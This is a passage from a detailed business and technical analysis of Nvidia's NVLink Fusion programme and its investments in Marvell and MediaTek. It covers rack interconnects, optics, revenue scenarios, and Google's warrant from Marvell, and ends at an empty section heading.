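Nvidia (2026) announced in November that Rebellions "plans to adopt" NVLink Fusion for its next accelerator, the R200, and that SK Telecom plans to install the resulting systems. The three companies have signed a memorandum of understanding, which usually records an intention without committing anyone to buy. De Looper (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Rebellions and SK Telecom sign NVLink Fusion MOU* that the R200's specifications were still undisclosed.

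NVLink is a mature technology, and Nvidia's switches and racks already run at scale with its own GPUs, but the combination of the chiplet with another company's compute die and software is untested. Engineers will need to measure how much of NVLink's bandwidth a custom accelerator can use in real workloads, how much delay the connection between the compute die and the chiplet adds, and how the network behaves when a chip fails.

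## The case that the deal widens customers' choice

A company that designs a good accelerator cannot run a large model on it until many copies of the chip work together in a rack. Nvidia and Marvell argue that they have made this step much easier because customers can now buy the rest of the rack ready-made. In the announcement Marvell (2026) published on 31 March, they promised "greater choice and flexibility" to customers "building on NVIDIA architectures". Marvell's chief executive, Matt Murphy, went further on the company's May earnings call, saying that hyperscalers would have "complete flexibility to mix and match custom and merchant capabilities" (Benzinga, *Full Transcript*). Merchant chips are those a supplier sells to any buyer, such as Nvidia's GPUs.

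### Building the rest of the rack alone

The switch chip is probably the hardest part to reproduce. In Benzinga's *Transcript* (2026) of the August earnings call, Murphy said that many companies had tried and failed to make the most complex Ethernet switches. These chips fill the reticle, the largest area a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure, and handle hundreds of very fast signals at once. A switch for a scale-up network raises many of the same difficulties.

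The cabling is a large job too. In a Blackwell-generation rack, each accelerator has 18 NVLink links, and each link carries 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s) each way. That takes two lanes running at 200 Gb/s, where a lane is a single stream of data with its own pair of copper wires:

18 links × 2 lanes × 2 directions = 72 pairs of wires per accelerator

72 pairs × 72 accelerators = 5,184 pairs per rack

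Engineers have to fit all of these into the rack, keep the signals from interfering with one another, and find faulty connections before a customer does. They also have to cool 72 accelerators packed closely enough for the wires to reach.

Then someone has to manufacture the rack in quantity, and parts for AI systems are scarce. Chris Koopmans, Marvell's chief operating officer, said on the May call that everything connected with AI had been in short supply for years. Marvell gives its main suppliers five-year forecasts, and it planned to pay suppliers about $1 billion in advance during the fiscal year to secure capacity. A newcomer with one untested chip would struggle to get the same treatment from suppliers, but Nvidia and Marvell promise their customers access to Nvidia's global supply chain.

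The companies' argument is especially strong on timing. Murphy said a new custom chip usually takes about two years to develop, while the chief executive of Rebellions estimated that reproducing Nvidia's interconnect, switches and rack would take three to four. If both estimates are right, a company that started the two projects together would finish its chip a year or more before the rack was ready, and Nvidia would release a faster GPU in the meantime.

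Marvell's *Scale Up Network Solutions for AI Infrastructure* presents the necessary expertise as something that a company cannot get by "assembling teams or integrating third-party IP" (ready-made circuit designs). Marvell's own history suggests otherwise. At the Computex trade show in June 2026, Murphy told the audience that Marvell had spent about $22.5 billion on acquisitions in ten years, and $18 billion on its own development. Much of its networking technology came with the companies it bought. So a rich company can buy this expertise, but very few could spend on that scale, and even Marvell needed a decade. (The money also paid for storage and custom-chip technology, so it is no estimate of what one rack costs to develop.)

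A ready-made rack saves more per chip for customers that install fewer chips. Suppose, for illustration, that developing a rack and its network costs $1 billion. A company that installs 50,000 accelerators would spend $20,000 per accelerator on development. A hyperscaler that installs a million would spend $1,000 on each, and might accept that cost to control its own design. To find the net saving from buying the ready-made rack, either customer would have to subtract what Nvidia charges for its switches and chiplets, and Nvidia doesn't publish those prices.

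### Why operators might want several kinds of accelerator

The companies also argue that customers now have more use for specialised chips. Training a large model keeps thousands of accelerators on one task for weeks, which suits a uniform cluster. Inference is more varied, because processing a prompt and generating the answer put different demands on a chip. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, add further demands. Murphy said in May that one request to an agent may lead to many queries to AI models, which may run in different parts of the cluster. Between queries, the agent may search the web, run a program or look up something it stored earlier.

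Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a similar argument when he joined Murphy on stage during the Computex keynote (Marvell, 2026). He described three generations of Nvidia's systems by their main purpose: Hopper for training, Grace Blackwell for fast inference from very large models, and Vera Rubin for running agents. He said a cloud company that wanted its own chip for part of this work could use NVLink Fusion to keep "the same system architecture". He called the result a "heterogeneous" data centre.

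Nvidia's own products support this reasoning. The company now offers the LPU, which originated at the start-up Groq, alongside its GPUs. The LPU keeps its data in SRAM, memory built into the chip. SRAM is much faster than the high-bandwidth memory beside a GPU, but it takes up far more silicon per byte, so each chip can hold only a small part of a model. The extra speed can justify the smaller capacity when generating text, because the hardware has to read the model's parameters again for each new token. Nvidia would have little reason to offer a second kind of accelerator if it thought GPUs were best for every stage of inference.

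Harlan Sur, an analyst at JP Morgan, recalled on the May call that Marvell had helped design the first LPU, and asked whether it had won orders for similar chips. Murphy agreed that demand was moving toward such chips but did not identify any orders.

A common rack would help an operator that wanted several of these types of chip. It could use the same power, cooling and spare parts throughout a building, and the same technicians could maintain all the racks. If its customers began to send longer prompts, it could order more racks of whichever chip processed prompts best, without redesigning the building. These benefits do not require GPUs and custom accelerators to share one NVLink network, an arrangement Nvidia has not announced.

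Murphy's claim of "complete flexibility" is still an exaggeration, because a program written for Nvidia's GPUs will not run on the custom chip. His description of Marvell as "uniquely providing the bridge" between custom and merchant chips is also exaggerated, because Nvidia makes the chiplet that connects them, and Marvell's rivals Alchip and MediaTek offer design services for it too.

There is good evidence that hyperscalers want specialised inference chips. Marvell expects its custom-chip revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028, and its July agreement with Google covers inference accelerators. But Google wants those chips for use with its TPUs, which have their own network, so demand for a variety of accelerators doesn't necessarily mean demand for connecting them through NVLink.

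### Where copper runs out

The optical part of the deal could matter more in later generations of hardware. Electrical signals fade as they travel along copper wire, and faster signals fade sooner. DataCentreNews UK's *Marvell targets AI connectivity bottleneck with NVIDIA boost* (2026) reports Murphy's rule of thumb that doubling the data rate halves the distance. A cable that reaches about 5 metres at 100 Gb/s per lane reaches 2.5 metres at 200 Gb/s, and the same rule gives 1.25 metres at 400 Gb/s.

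A data-centre rack is about 2 metres tall, and cables also have to run across it and around other equipment. Murphy therefore expects copper to be unable to connect the whole rack at 400 Gb/s, though it could still serve the shortest links. In the Blackwell generation, NVLink already ran at about 200 Gb/s per lane, which he described as the last speed at which copper is enough, according to ServeTheHome's *Marvell Computex 2026 Keynote Live Coverage* (2026).

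These distances are approximate. Marvell's *Next Up for Custom AI Accelerators* says passive copper cables, which have no electronics to strengthen the signal, reach about 1 metre at 200 Gb/s, and concludes that this is too short for a single rack. Nvidia has nevertheless connected 72 Blackwell GPUs with copper at about that rate. The reach depends on the thickness of the cable, the quality of the circuits at each end and how many errors the system can correct. Engineers can also add lanes instead of making each one faster, if there is room for the extra wires.

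Marvell sells optical parts, so it benefits if customers think copper will soon be obsolete. But Huang told the Computex audience to use copper "as much as we can for as long as we can", and predicted that data centres would install large amounts of both copper and optics over the next five to ten years. He agreed, though, that copper has limits in bandwidth and distance.

### Moving the optics next to the chip

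Most optical links in data centres use pluggable modules, which slot into the front panel of a switch or server. An electrical signal leaves the chip and crosses the circuit board to the module, which turns it into light and sends it down a glass fibre. The signal degrades on the way, so the module usually contains a digital signal processor (DSP) that cleans it up. Marvell is a major supplier of these processors and the amplifiers that work with them.

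Pluggable modules suit the links between racks, but a scale-up network has far more connections. Each Blackwell GPU sends 7.2 terabits per second (Tb/s) each way over NVLink. With modules that carry 1.6 Tb/s, the fastest that Marvell's customers are now installing in quantity, a rack would need:

7.2 Tb/s ÷ 1.6 Tb/s = 4.5 modules per GPU

4.5 modules × 72 GPUs × 2 ends = 648 modules

If each module drew 25 watts, which is plausible at this speed, the modules would use about 16 kilowatts in total. That is enough power to run eight more accelerators at 2,000 watts each.

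Co-packaged optics avoid much of this by converting the signal to light inside the chip's package. The electrical signal travels millimetres instead of crossing a board, so it needs less power and correction. Near-packaged optics are a compromise between the two designs.

| Design | Where the signal becomes light | What happens when the optics fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pluggable module | At the front panel | A technician swaps the module |
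| Near-packaged optics (NPO) | On the circuit board, close to the chip's package | A technician may be able to replace the optics separately |
| Co-packaged optics (CPO) | Inside the chip's package | The operator may have to replace the package, including the chip |

Murphy does not expect co-packaged optics to replace pluggable modules in scale-out networks. He told investors in August that scale-up networks would take several years to move from copper to optics, and that customers were still comparing designs on cost, power and maturity. According to Marvell's *Co-Packaged Optics for Next Wave AI Data Centers*, data-centre companies will also have to change how they design and install computing and switching equipment.

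#### What Marvell bought with Celestial AI

When Marvell bought Celestial AI, it gained Photonic Fabric, a chiplet that gives an accelerator or switch an optical connection. The first version is meant to carry 16 Tb/s (2 TB/s), similar to the NVLink connection on a recent Nvidia GPU.

Marvell agreed to buy Celestial for $1 billion in cash and about 27.2 million shares, then worth $2.25 billion. Converge Digest's *Marvell Bets Big on Optical Scale Up* reported that Celestial's owners can earn up to the same number of shares again. They receive a third of the extra shares if Celestial's cumulative revenue reaches $500 million by the end of fiscal 2029, and all of them if it reaches $2 billion.

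Marvell forecast at the time that Celestial's revenue would reach an annual rate of $500 million at the end of fiscal 2028 and $1 billion a year later, according to Carroll, the editor of Converge Digest. If sales rose steadily between those dates, they would total a little under $1 billion by the deadline. The sellers would then pass the first target comfortably, but sales would have to be much higher than Marvell forecast before it owed them the full amount.

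Photonic Fabric may help NVLink's competitors more than NVLink. Carroll said it aligned with Marvell's plans for UALink. Marvell completed the purchase in February 2026, before the Nvidia deal, so customers would have had access to the technology without that deal. Nvidia could widen their choice by letting Marvell's optics carry NVLink traffic, perhaps between racks, but the companies have not announced a product that does this.

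#### What had shipped by late 2026

By May 2026, Marvell had shipped more than a million modules based on its silicon photonics over about ten years, for longer-distance links between data centres. It was also selling growing volumes of DSPs for 1.6 Tb/s modules.

Marvell's optics for scale-up networks were at an earlier stage. Murphy said in May that one large hyperscaler had chosen the Celestial technology for its next generation of custom accelerators, and Marvell was preparing the chiplet for mass production. On stage in June, he showed a switch with co-packaged optics that ServeTheHome called "vastly smaller" than the conventional switch beside it. In August he said he expected the first customer deployments as early as 2027.

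Marvell's forecasts show how small this business still was. In May it expected about $300 million from all scale-up optics in fiscal 2028, which begins in February 2027. It raised that forecast in August without giving a new figure. Even double the May forecast would be only about 3% of the $18 billion in total revenue Marvell then expected for the year.

The companies' larger ambitions will take longer to achieve. Murphy told the Computex audience that optical links could let a scale-up network grow from 144 accelerators to thousands. Operators could also keep processors and memory in separate pools and combine them as each job required. *Marvell details vision of optically-interconnected data centers spanning across thousands of kilometers* (Shilov, 2026) also covers this idea. If the systems work as Murphy described, customers would have much more freedom than they do with a rack that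 holds a fixed number of chips.

### Which customers gain an option

NVLink Fusion lets customers put their own accelerator in Nvidia's rack, which they once could not do. Constellation Research's *Nvidia launches NVLink Fusion to connect any CPU with its GPU* (2025) reported that when Huang introduced the programme, he said he was happiest when customers bought everything from Nvidia but was also glad if they bought just something.

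The Marvell deal itself added less, because Marvell and its rivals were already offering to design chips for NVLink in 2025. Its additions are in networking and photonics, and customers will be able to judge them when the companies announce specific products.

New entrants to custom chips probably benefit most from the programme, because they have no rack of their own and too few chips to spread the cost of developing one. DIGITIMES also took the view in April 2026 that new entrants would benefit most. Google is at the other extreme, with an established private network for its TPUs and enough volume to pay for it.

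Murphy said in May that some customers were using PCIe switches for their scale-up networks and would soon need something faster. He listed UALink, ESUN (an Ethernet-based alternative) and NVLink as the replacements. NVLink Fusion gives these customers another option, which is useful if the alternatives arrive late. A company that wants to stop depending on Nvidia gains nothing directly, because it would still need Nvidia's switches.

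Neither company has published evidence that customers save time or money. In 2025 Nvidia promised cloud providers an "easy path" to large systems using any custom chip, and Murphy has since spoken of faster time to market, but neither company gave a figure in months or dollars. The most specific figure is still the Rebellions estimate, which came from an Nvidia partner. DIGITIMES noted that Google's TPU may cost less to own and run than Nvidia's systems, so a company with enough volume might save more by building its own network.

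A fair comparison would run the same accelerator on NVLink and on another network, and compare the development time, the price of Nvidia's parts and the cost per token. Nobody outside the companies can do this until customers have systems running, and Amazon does not expect that to happen at scale before the second half of 2027.

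## The case that the deal keeps Nvidia central

A customer that puts its own accelerator in an Nvidia rack still buys parts from Nvidia, and many commentators thought this was the main reason for the Marvell deal. On the day of the announcement, Singh and Lamba wrote for Reuters that Nvidia wanted to remain central to AI computing while some companies chose custom processors over its expensive ones.

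Tom's Hardware compared NVLink Fusion to a tax on custom chips, since a customer that replaces Nvidia's GPUs still pays Nvidia for every rack it installs. According to TelecomTV, Nvidia admits other companies' chips because customers are wary of depending on one supplier, so it benefits from working with rivals and offering options, but it still wants to be in the "driving seat".

A few days later, The Next Web's *Nvidia's $2 billion Marvell bet is not an investment* (2026) called the deal a "toll booth" and claimed that every custom chip Marvell designs for Amazon, Google and Microsoft would bring Nvidia revenue. This is an overstatement because Nvidia earns money only from customers that choose its products, and a hyperscaler can use another network or develop its own, as Google did for the TPU. The comparison with a tax has the same weakness, since taxes are compulsory.

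This argument predates the Marvell investment. Invezz's *nvidia opens nvlink fusion ecosystem expands taiwan ai footprint with foxconn partnership* (2025) quoted the technology analyst Ray Wang, who said at NVLink Fusion's launch that the programme "consolidates Nvidia as the centre of next-generation AI factories". His point was that Nvidia could now sell to data centres built around custom chips. The argument therefore depends mostly on NVLink Fusion itself. The $2 billion investment gave Nvidia closer ties to Marvell, a design house that could bring customers to the programme.

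### Why a variety of workloads might help Nvidia

Jacob Bourne, an analyst at the research firm EMarketer, told Reuters that admitting specialised chips "helps Nvidia remain a key access point for increasingly diverse AI workloads". If no single chip is best for every job, customers will buy some chips that Nvidia doesn't make. A company that connects all the chips can earn something from each of them.

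Matt Kimball of the analyst firm Moor Insights & Strategy made a similar argument in Network World's *With new Marvell deal, Nvidia is chasing the AI control layer* (2026). He expects nearly every large business to use a mixture of chips, even if most come from Nvidia. He thinks control of the network and software that connect them then matters most, and that Nvidia is trying to control both.

Burke (2026), in *Will NVIDIA Investment Accelerate Marvell's XPU Growth?*, agreed that Nvidia was accepting systems that mix its chips with other companies' while keeping control of the interconnect and software. Burke works for Futurum, a research firm that discloses business with the companies in the article. He saw Marvell's 18 "XPU sockets" as a source of pressure on Nvidia. These are places in customers' systems for which Marvell has won the chip design. According to The Next Web, 12 are for Amazon,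 Google, Microsoft and Meta, and six are for newer AI customers. Some of the chips may not replace a GPU, since Marvell's custom work includes storage and network controllers.

Kimball's term for what Nvidia is building, a "universal control layer", overstates what NVLink does. In Nvidia's recent descriptions, custom accelerators and GPUs are in separate racks joined by the scale-out network, where Nvidia competes with other sellers of Ethernet equipment. An operator with several kinds of accelerator could use a different scale-up network for each kind and still pass work between racks. More variety in chips gives Nvidia more racks to compete for but doesn't force customers to choose NVLink. The argument would be much stronger if Nvidia offered a single NVLink network that mixed GPUs with custom accelerators.

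Kimball also said that the vast majority of businesses will not build systems around NVLink or UALink themselves. They rely on cloud providers and server manufacturers for that. So a small number of hyperscalers and AI developers will make most of the decisions, and they are the customers best able to pay for an alternative.

### How Nvidia earns from a chip it did not design

The argument starts from the well-supported assumption that customers will replace some of their GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia pours $3.5 billion into MediaTek* lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as companies developing accelerators, partly to buy fewer expensive GPUs. The research firm Counterpoint forecast in January 2026 that shipments of custom AI chips for servers would triple between 2024 and 2027.

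Nvidia can do little to stop these companies from developing custom chips. They have enough money, and several design houses want the work. Nvidia could make custom chips less attractive by cutting its GPU prices, but it would then earn less on every GPU, including those that customers would have bought anyway.

Nvidia's other option is to sell the parts around the custom chip. Anton Shilov explained in his Tom's Hardware article on MediaTek that Nvidia wants customers to connect their accelerators through NVLink, pair them with its CPUs and install them in its racks and networks. IEEE ComSoc's *Nvidia–MediaTek Deepen AI Platform Collaboration* describes this as a hedge against the hyperscalers' own chips, and lists memory and chip packaging among Nvidia's remaining sources of revenue. Contracts may also include a licence fee.

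The customer can also easily order Nvidia GPU racks for the same building if its next chip is late or disappointing, because it already has the power supply, cooling and management software for them. NVIDIA (2026) promises that accelerators designed on the platform can "evolve alongside future NVIDIA architectures". That saves the customer from redesigning everything for each generation, but ties its plans to Nvidia's release schedule.

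CUDA matters less to the deal than some commentators assumed, because custom accelerators cannot run CUDA programs, whichever network they use. The Next Web had credited CUDA with making NVLink Fusion the easiest choice for customers that need working hardware quickly. Nvidia's communication library and rack-management tools are more relevant. CUDA would matter again if a customer returned to GPUs, because its engineers could run their old CUDA programs.

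Nvidia might also gain bargaining power over time. IEEE ComSoc warned in its analysis of the MediaTek deal that Nvidia gains leverage when Marvell and MediaTek both build on NVLink Fusion. A hyperscaler whose accelerator works only with NVLink would have to redesign part of its system to avoid paying Nvidia's price for switches and chiplets. Nvidia could sell those parts cheaply at first and raise the price once customers depend on them, though there is no public evidence that it plans to.

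### What Nvidia would keep

To illustrate the revenue at stake, suppose a rack of Nvidia GPUs costs 100 units, with 70 going to GPUs, 15 to other Nvidia parts, and 15 to other companies for things such as cooling and power equipment. All of these figures are invented, including the table's breakdown of Nvidia's other parts.

| What the customer installs | GPUs | NVLink switches | Nvidia CPUs and other networking | Nvidia's total |
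|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | 70 | 7 | 8 | 85 |
| Custom accelerators with NVLink and Nvidia's other parts | 0 | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Custom accelerators with NVLink and the customer's own CPUs and networking | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Custom accelerators in an open rack with no Nvidia parts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the customer moves to custom accelerators, Nvidia loses 70 units of revenue even if the customer keeps NVLink and everything else. Without NVLink Fusion, it could lose all 85. The programme therefore protects about 18% of Nvidia's original revenue from the rack (15 ÷ 85), far too little to replace the lost GPU sales.

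Nvidia earns even less if the customer supplies its own CPUs and network cards, as Amazon plans to do with Trainium4. Nvidia then keeps 7 units, or about 8%. It would earn somewhat more than the table shows because each custom accelerator needs an NVLink chiplet, which a GPU does not. Zero is the lowest possible figure for an open rack, which could still contain Nvidia CPUs or Ethernet equipment.

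NVLink Fusion could even reduce Nvidia's revenue. By making custom accelerators easier to install, it may persuade some customers to stop buying GPUs sooner than they otherwise would. In the example, Nvidia gains 15 units from each NVLink Fusion rack that would otherwise have been an open rack, but loses 70 from each one that would otherwise have held GPUs. If *p* is the share of NVLink Fusion racks that would have held GPUs, Nvidia's average gain per rack is:

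15 × (1 − *p*) − 70 × *p* = 15 − 85*p*

Nvidia comes out ahead only if *p*, the share of these racks that replace GPU racks it would have sold, is below about 18%. For customers that bring their own CPUs and networking, the limit falls to about 8%.

The calculation is too unfavorable to Nvidia while GPUs are scarce, because Nvidia can sell the GPUs that one customer turns down to another. It also omits the benefit of keeping customers away from a competing network, whose suppliers would then have less money to improve it. Nvidia still faces the basic problem that it needs custom-chip customers to choose NVLink but does not want many GPU customers to switch to custom chips.

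Nvidia also can't expect to reach the whole market. Counterpoint projected that Broadcom would have 60% of the market for custom AI chip design in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware, and Broadcom had not joined NVLink Fusion when Nvidia invested in Marvell. If the other 40% of custom racks all used NVLink and Nvidia's other parts, Nvidia would earn an average of 6 units from each custom rack (40% of 15), compared with 85 from a GPU rack. Broadcom could join later, or its customers could take their designs elsewhere, but claims that Nvidia collects money on every custom chip leave out Broadcom, the larger of the two main design houses.

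### Investments in customers and suppliers

The Marvell deal was one of many investments Nvidia made in companies it works with. TelecomTV's list shows that it was at least Nvidia's fifth $2 billion investment of 2026, after CoreWeave, Nebius, Lumentum and Coherent. Tom's Hardware called it the second, after the January investment in CoreWeave, a cloud company. Nvidia had also invested in Intel and Nokia in 2025.

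| Company | Nvidia's investment | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $2 billion | Expand a cloud company that uses Nvidia hardware |
| Nebius | $2 billion | Expand a builder and operator of AI data centres |
| Lumentum | $2 billion | Develop optical parts for AI networks |
| Coherent | $2 billion | Develop optical parts for AI networks |
| Intel | $5 billion | Connect Intel's Xeon CPUs to Nvidia's hardware through NVLink |
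| Nokia | $1 billion | Promote AI computing in mobile networks |

CoreWeave and Nebius buy Nvidia's hardware and rent out computing power. When Nvidia invests in such a company, some of the money can return to it as hardware orders, an arrangement often called circular financing. This raises Nvidia's sales but makes it harder to tell how much demand would exist without Nvidia's money. Nvidia is also one of CoreWeave's customers and has committed to buying more than $6 billion of its services through 2032. If CoreWeave got into trouble, Nvidia could lose money on its CoreWeave shares and lose hardware sales at the same time.

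An investment in a supplier does not lead to GPU orders in this way. Burke explained that Nvidia's customers increasingly want optical links, but Nvidia does not fully control the supply of the necessary parts. Lumentum, Coherent and Marvell all make such parts, so the Marvell deal is partly an investment in a supplier. The deal is unusual because Marvell also helps customers replace GPUs. Shah described Nvidia's deals with the three companies as "co-opetition partnerships" (cooperation between competitors) and expected them to put pressure on AMD and Broadcom.

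The Next Web suggested that these investments might also slow UALink, the open alternative to NVLink. Intel and Marvell both back UALink, according to Network World, and both have received money from Nvidia. The Next Web gave no example of either company holding back its work on the standard. Nvidia cannot vote for Marvell's directors, so any influence over Marvell would probably come through the business relationship.

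Nvidia also had a simpler motive, which was to make money on the shares. In the video transcript *【0602直播】COMPUTEX 2026 Matt Murphy 馬特·墨菲 Chairman and CEO, Marvell總裁暨執行長* (2026), Murphy thanks Jensen Huang for the investment, and Huang replies, "who doesn't love making money?" Marvell's shares should do well if custom chips do, so the stake offers Nvidia some protection against lost GPU sales. That protection is small, since Nvidia's gain at the price in Google's August warrant was about $2.5 billion, or roughly one week of its operating profit in fiscal 2026.

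### A similar deal with MediaTek

Five months after the Marvell deal, Nvidia made a larger investment in MediaTek, one of Marvell's competitors. MediaTek is a Taiwanese company best known for smartphone processors, but it also designs custom AI accelerators. On 31 August 2026, Nvidia announced that it had bought $3.5 billion of MediaTek's convertible bonds and that MediaTek would adopt NVLink Fusion as a foundation for its customers' accelerators.

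MediaTek's custom-chip business had been growing quickly. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia invests $3.5B in MediaTek as part of expanded AI chip partnership* (2026) reported that the company had recently doubled its full-year forecast for data-centre chip revenue to $2 billion. That forecast exceeds the roughly $1.5 billion Marvell earned from custom chips in the fiscal year that ended in January, although Marvell's business was growing too.

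Nvidia bought roughly 90% of the bonds on offer, according to Liu (2026), reporting for DIGITIMES. MediaTek said the sale was the largest of its kind by any company in Taiwan's capital market.

A convertible bond is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If MediaTek's share price rises enough, Nvidia can convert the bonds and profit from the increase. Otherwise, Nvidia can normally hold the bonds until they fall due and get its money back, provided MediaTek can pay. Nvidia's investment in Marvell is less protected because Marvell does not have to buy back the preferred shares.

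The technical plan resembles Marvell's. A customer brings its accelerator design to MediaTek, which adapts the connections, memory and packaging to the customer's needs. The NVLink chiplet can use electrical or optical links, and the accelerator can be paired with Rosa, a newer Nvidia CPU than Vera. The plan also includes Nvidia's NVHBM memory, which was not part of the Marvell announcement in March. If Nvidia charges for its part of that memory, it could earn more from each custom accelerator than from the chiplet alone.

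Patrizio (2026), in *Nvidia invests $3.5B in MediaTek to extend its grip on AI*, wrote that MediaTek would adopt NVLink Fusion in return for the investment. The companies did not describe it as an exchange, and Nvidia had already named MediaTek as an NVLink Fusion partner in 2025, which makes a simple exchange less likely. The 2026 partnership also covers PC processors and chips for cars, so Nvidia had other reasons to invest. Even so, the securities firm Yuanta considered NVLink Fusion the most important part of the agreement, according to IEEE ComSoc.

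Patrizio saw the deal as a way to lock customers in, since NVLink Fusion is unlikely to connect to processors from AMD. A customer that also wanted AMD's GPUs would need a second scale-up network for them. IEEE ComSoc went further and argued that the bonds and the licence effectively bind MediaTek to Nvidia and end its independence as a chip designer. The published terms do not support so strong a conclusion. According to SiliconANGLE, MediaTek's customers choose from a catalogue of interconnects that includes NVLink Fusion.

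The deal makes Nvidia less dependent on Marvell. A hyperscaler that left Marvell for MediaTek could now keep the same NVLink network and racks. The two design houses would compete on price and engineering, and Nvidia would sell the switches and chiplets in either case. But neither deal guarantees that a hyperscaler will want these parts, and Nvidia and MediaTek did not name a customer for their accelerators either.

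## The case that Marvell remains a supplier to every side

Marvell designs chips for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which all develop accelerators so they can buy less from Nvidia. In this reading of the deal, Nvidia's $2 billion investment changes little, because Marvell would lose far more by favouring Nvidia over those customers than Nvidia has paid it. Marvell's chief executive said in the proxy statement that the custom-chip business had grown from "effectively zero" in a few years. The business could shrink as quickly if customers stopped trusting Marvell with their plans, since they can take the next generation of a chip to Broadcom, Alchip or MediaTek.

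### How much of Marvell Nvidia bought

Nvidia's preferred shares convert into at most 21,778,000 common shares, according to Marvell's March filing. Google Finance's *Marvell Technology Inc* listed 875.77 million shares outstanding at the end of August 2026. Adding Nvidia's shares to the total gives its stake:

21.778 million ÷ (875.77 million + 21.778 million) ≈ 2.4%

The share count is from five months after the deal, but this hardly changes the estimate of Nvidia's stake. If Marvell had 3% fewer shares in March, the stake was 2.5%.

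At Nvidia's conversion price of about $91.84, Marvell's common stock was worth roughly $80 billion. Reuters' *Nvidia bets $2 billion on Marvell as rising AI adoption fuels competition* (2026) reported that the shares rose more than 9% before the market opened on 31 March. That added about $7 billion to Marvell's value, over three times Nvidia's investment. Investors apparently valued the association with Nvidia much more than the cash, which gives Marvell's managers some reason to keep Nvidia happy.

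The value of the stake has since moved a great deal.

| Date in 2026 | Marvell share price | Value of Nvidia's stake |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March (conversion price) | $91.84 | $2.0 billion |
| 28 August | $216.62 | $4.7 billion |
| 28 October | about $252 | $5.5 billion |
| Early December | about $161 | $3.5 billion |

The October price comes from the terms of Marvell's agreement to buy Lumentum. The December price comes from *Marvell Technology, Inc. (MRVL) Stock Analysis*, an InTickers page dated 4 December. At the December price, Nvidia's gain was about $1.5 billion, or 76%.

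Nvidia could not put much pressure on Marvell by threatening to sell its shares. According to Google Finance, investors traded an average of 23.7 million Marvell shares a day in August, slightly more than Nvidia's whole stake. Nvidia also cannot ask for its money back, so Marvell keeps the $2 billion even if it never sells a chip that uses NVLink.

### Google's agreement and warrant

Four months after Nvidia invested, Marvell signed a much larger agreement with Google. According to Marvell's August filing, the agreement covers inference accelerators; controllers for storage, networking and memory; and chips that process data near where it is stored. All of these are for use with Google's TPU, which has its own scale-up network, so Marvell's most important new custom-chip agreement since March does not depend on NVLink.

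On 18 August Marvell also gave Google a warrant to buy up to 58,970,907 new shares at $206.58 each until 18 August 2033. If Marvell's shares trade at $300, Google can gain $93.42 on each share it buys, and it can wait if they trade below $206.58.

Google has to earn most of this right. About 1.4 million of the shares vest (become available to buy) in quarterly instalments over the first year. The other 57.6 million vest in 240 equal steps, one for each $500 million of revenue that Marvell receives from the custom products:

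57,610,040 shares ÷ 240 ≈ 240,000 shares per step

240 × $500 million = $120 billion for all the steps

The full warrant equals 6.7% of the shares outstanding in August, commonly reported as 7%. If Google exercised the whole warrant, it would pay Marvell $12.2 billion and own about 6.3% of the enlarged company.

Google is unlikely to earn the full warrant. The purchases count from August 2026 to the end of Marvell's fiscal 2033, about six and a half years, so Google would have to spend an average of $18.5 billion a year. Marvell expects just over $10 billion in custom-chip revenue from all customers in fiscal 2029, according to Futurum Group's *Marvell Attaches Across Google's TPU Stack With a Warrant Vesting Toward $120B* (2026). If Google alone spent $10 billion every year, it would earn just over half of the warrant.

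#### What the warrant rewards

The warrant works like a rebate whose size depends on Marvell's share price. For each $500 million Google spends, it gets the right to buy about 240,000 shares at $206.58.

| Marvell share price when Google exercises | Google's gain per $500 million spent | Effective rebate |
|---|---|---|
| $206.58 or less | None | 0% |
| $250 | $10.4 million | 2.1% |
| $300 | $22.4 million | 4.5% |
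| $400 | $46.4 million | 9.3% |

At the early December price, Google would have gained nothing by exercising its right, but the right still had value because the shares have until 2033 to recover. A rebate of a few per cent can matter when a customer is choosing between two design houses with similar offers, but it would not make up for a late or inefficient chip.

The warrant encourages Google to give Marvell more of the work but doesn't commit it to do so. The filing describes Google's purchases as "discretionary", and Google has other suppliers. According to Futurum Group, Broadcom is under contract with Google through 2031, and MediaTek works on lower-cost TPUs.

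Nvidia's stake creates a different incentive. Nvidia paid for its shares at the start, and the number it owns does not depend on how many NVLink chips Marvell sells or how much Nvidia buys. A $10 rise in Marvell's share price is worth about $218 million to Nvidia, whether the rise comes from sales of NVLink chips or of chips for TPU racks. Google would have to buy $43 billion of custom products before its warrant covered as many shares as Nvidia already owns, and Google would still have to pay for those shares.

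Google's warrant is tied to Marvell's future revenue, with each step representing another $500 million in sales, while Nvidia's $2 billion was a single payment. If Marvell neglected Google's chips to please Nvidia, it would risk those sales and get no more money from Nvidia's investment. Nvidia could reward Marvell in other ways, such as ordering optical parts or giving more support to Marvell's NVLink customers, but those rewards would come from the commercial partnership, not the investment.

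### Marvell's results since the deal

Marvell's growth has accelerated in every quarter since Nvidia invested. The figures below come from the company's results for the first (Marvell, 2026) and second (Marvell, 2026) quarters of fiscal 2027, and from the third-quarter release that TechPowerUp reproduced on 1 December.

| Quarter of fiscal 2027 | Revenue | Growth from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
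| First (February to April 2026) | $2.418 billion | 28% |
| Second (May to July) | $2.739 billion | 37% |
| Third (August to October) | $3.155 billion | 52% |
| Fourth (forecast) | $3.9 billion, plus or minus 5% | about 75% |

If Marvell meets the middle of its forecast, revenue for the year will be about $12.2 billion, up from $8.2 billion the year before. The company also raised its fiscal 2028 revenue outlook to more than $22 billion. It expects custom-chip revenue to more than double that year, and it has added a custom-chip customer.

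Marvell did not attribute any of this to NVLink Fusion in the December release. Murphy credited strong demand across the data-centre business and said AI-related bookings were "exceptionally strong". Nvidia's investment appears only in an accounting note. Marvell now calculates earnings per share by the "two-class method", which divides profit between common and preferred stockholders, because it issued the preferred shares in March.

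NVLink Fusion probably contributed little to these results. A custom chip takes about two years to develop, so a design begun with the March partnership would not bring in significant production revenue until 2028. Marvell has offered NVLink Fusion since May 2025, and a customer that started then could be close to production, but neither company has named one. The results therefore support the claim that Marvell does well without NVLink Fusion, but they are too early to show whether the programme will matter later.

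### The Lumentum purchase

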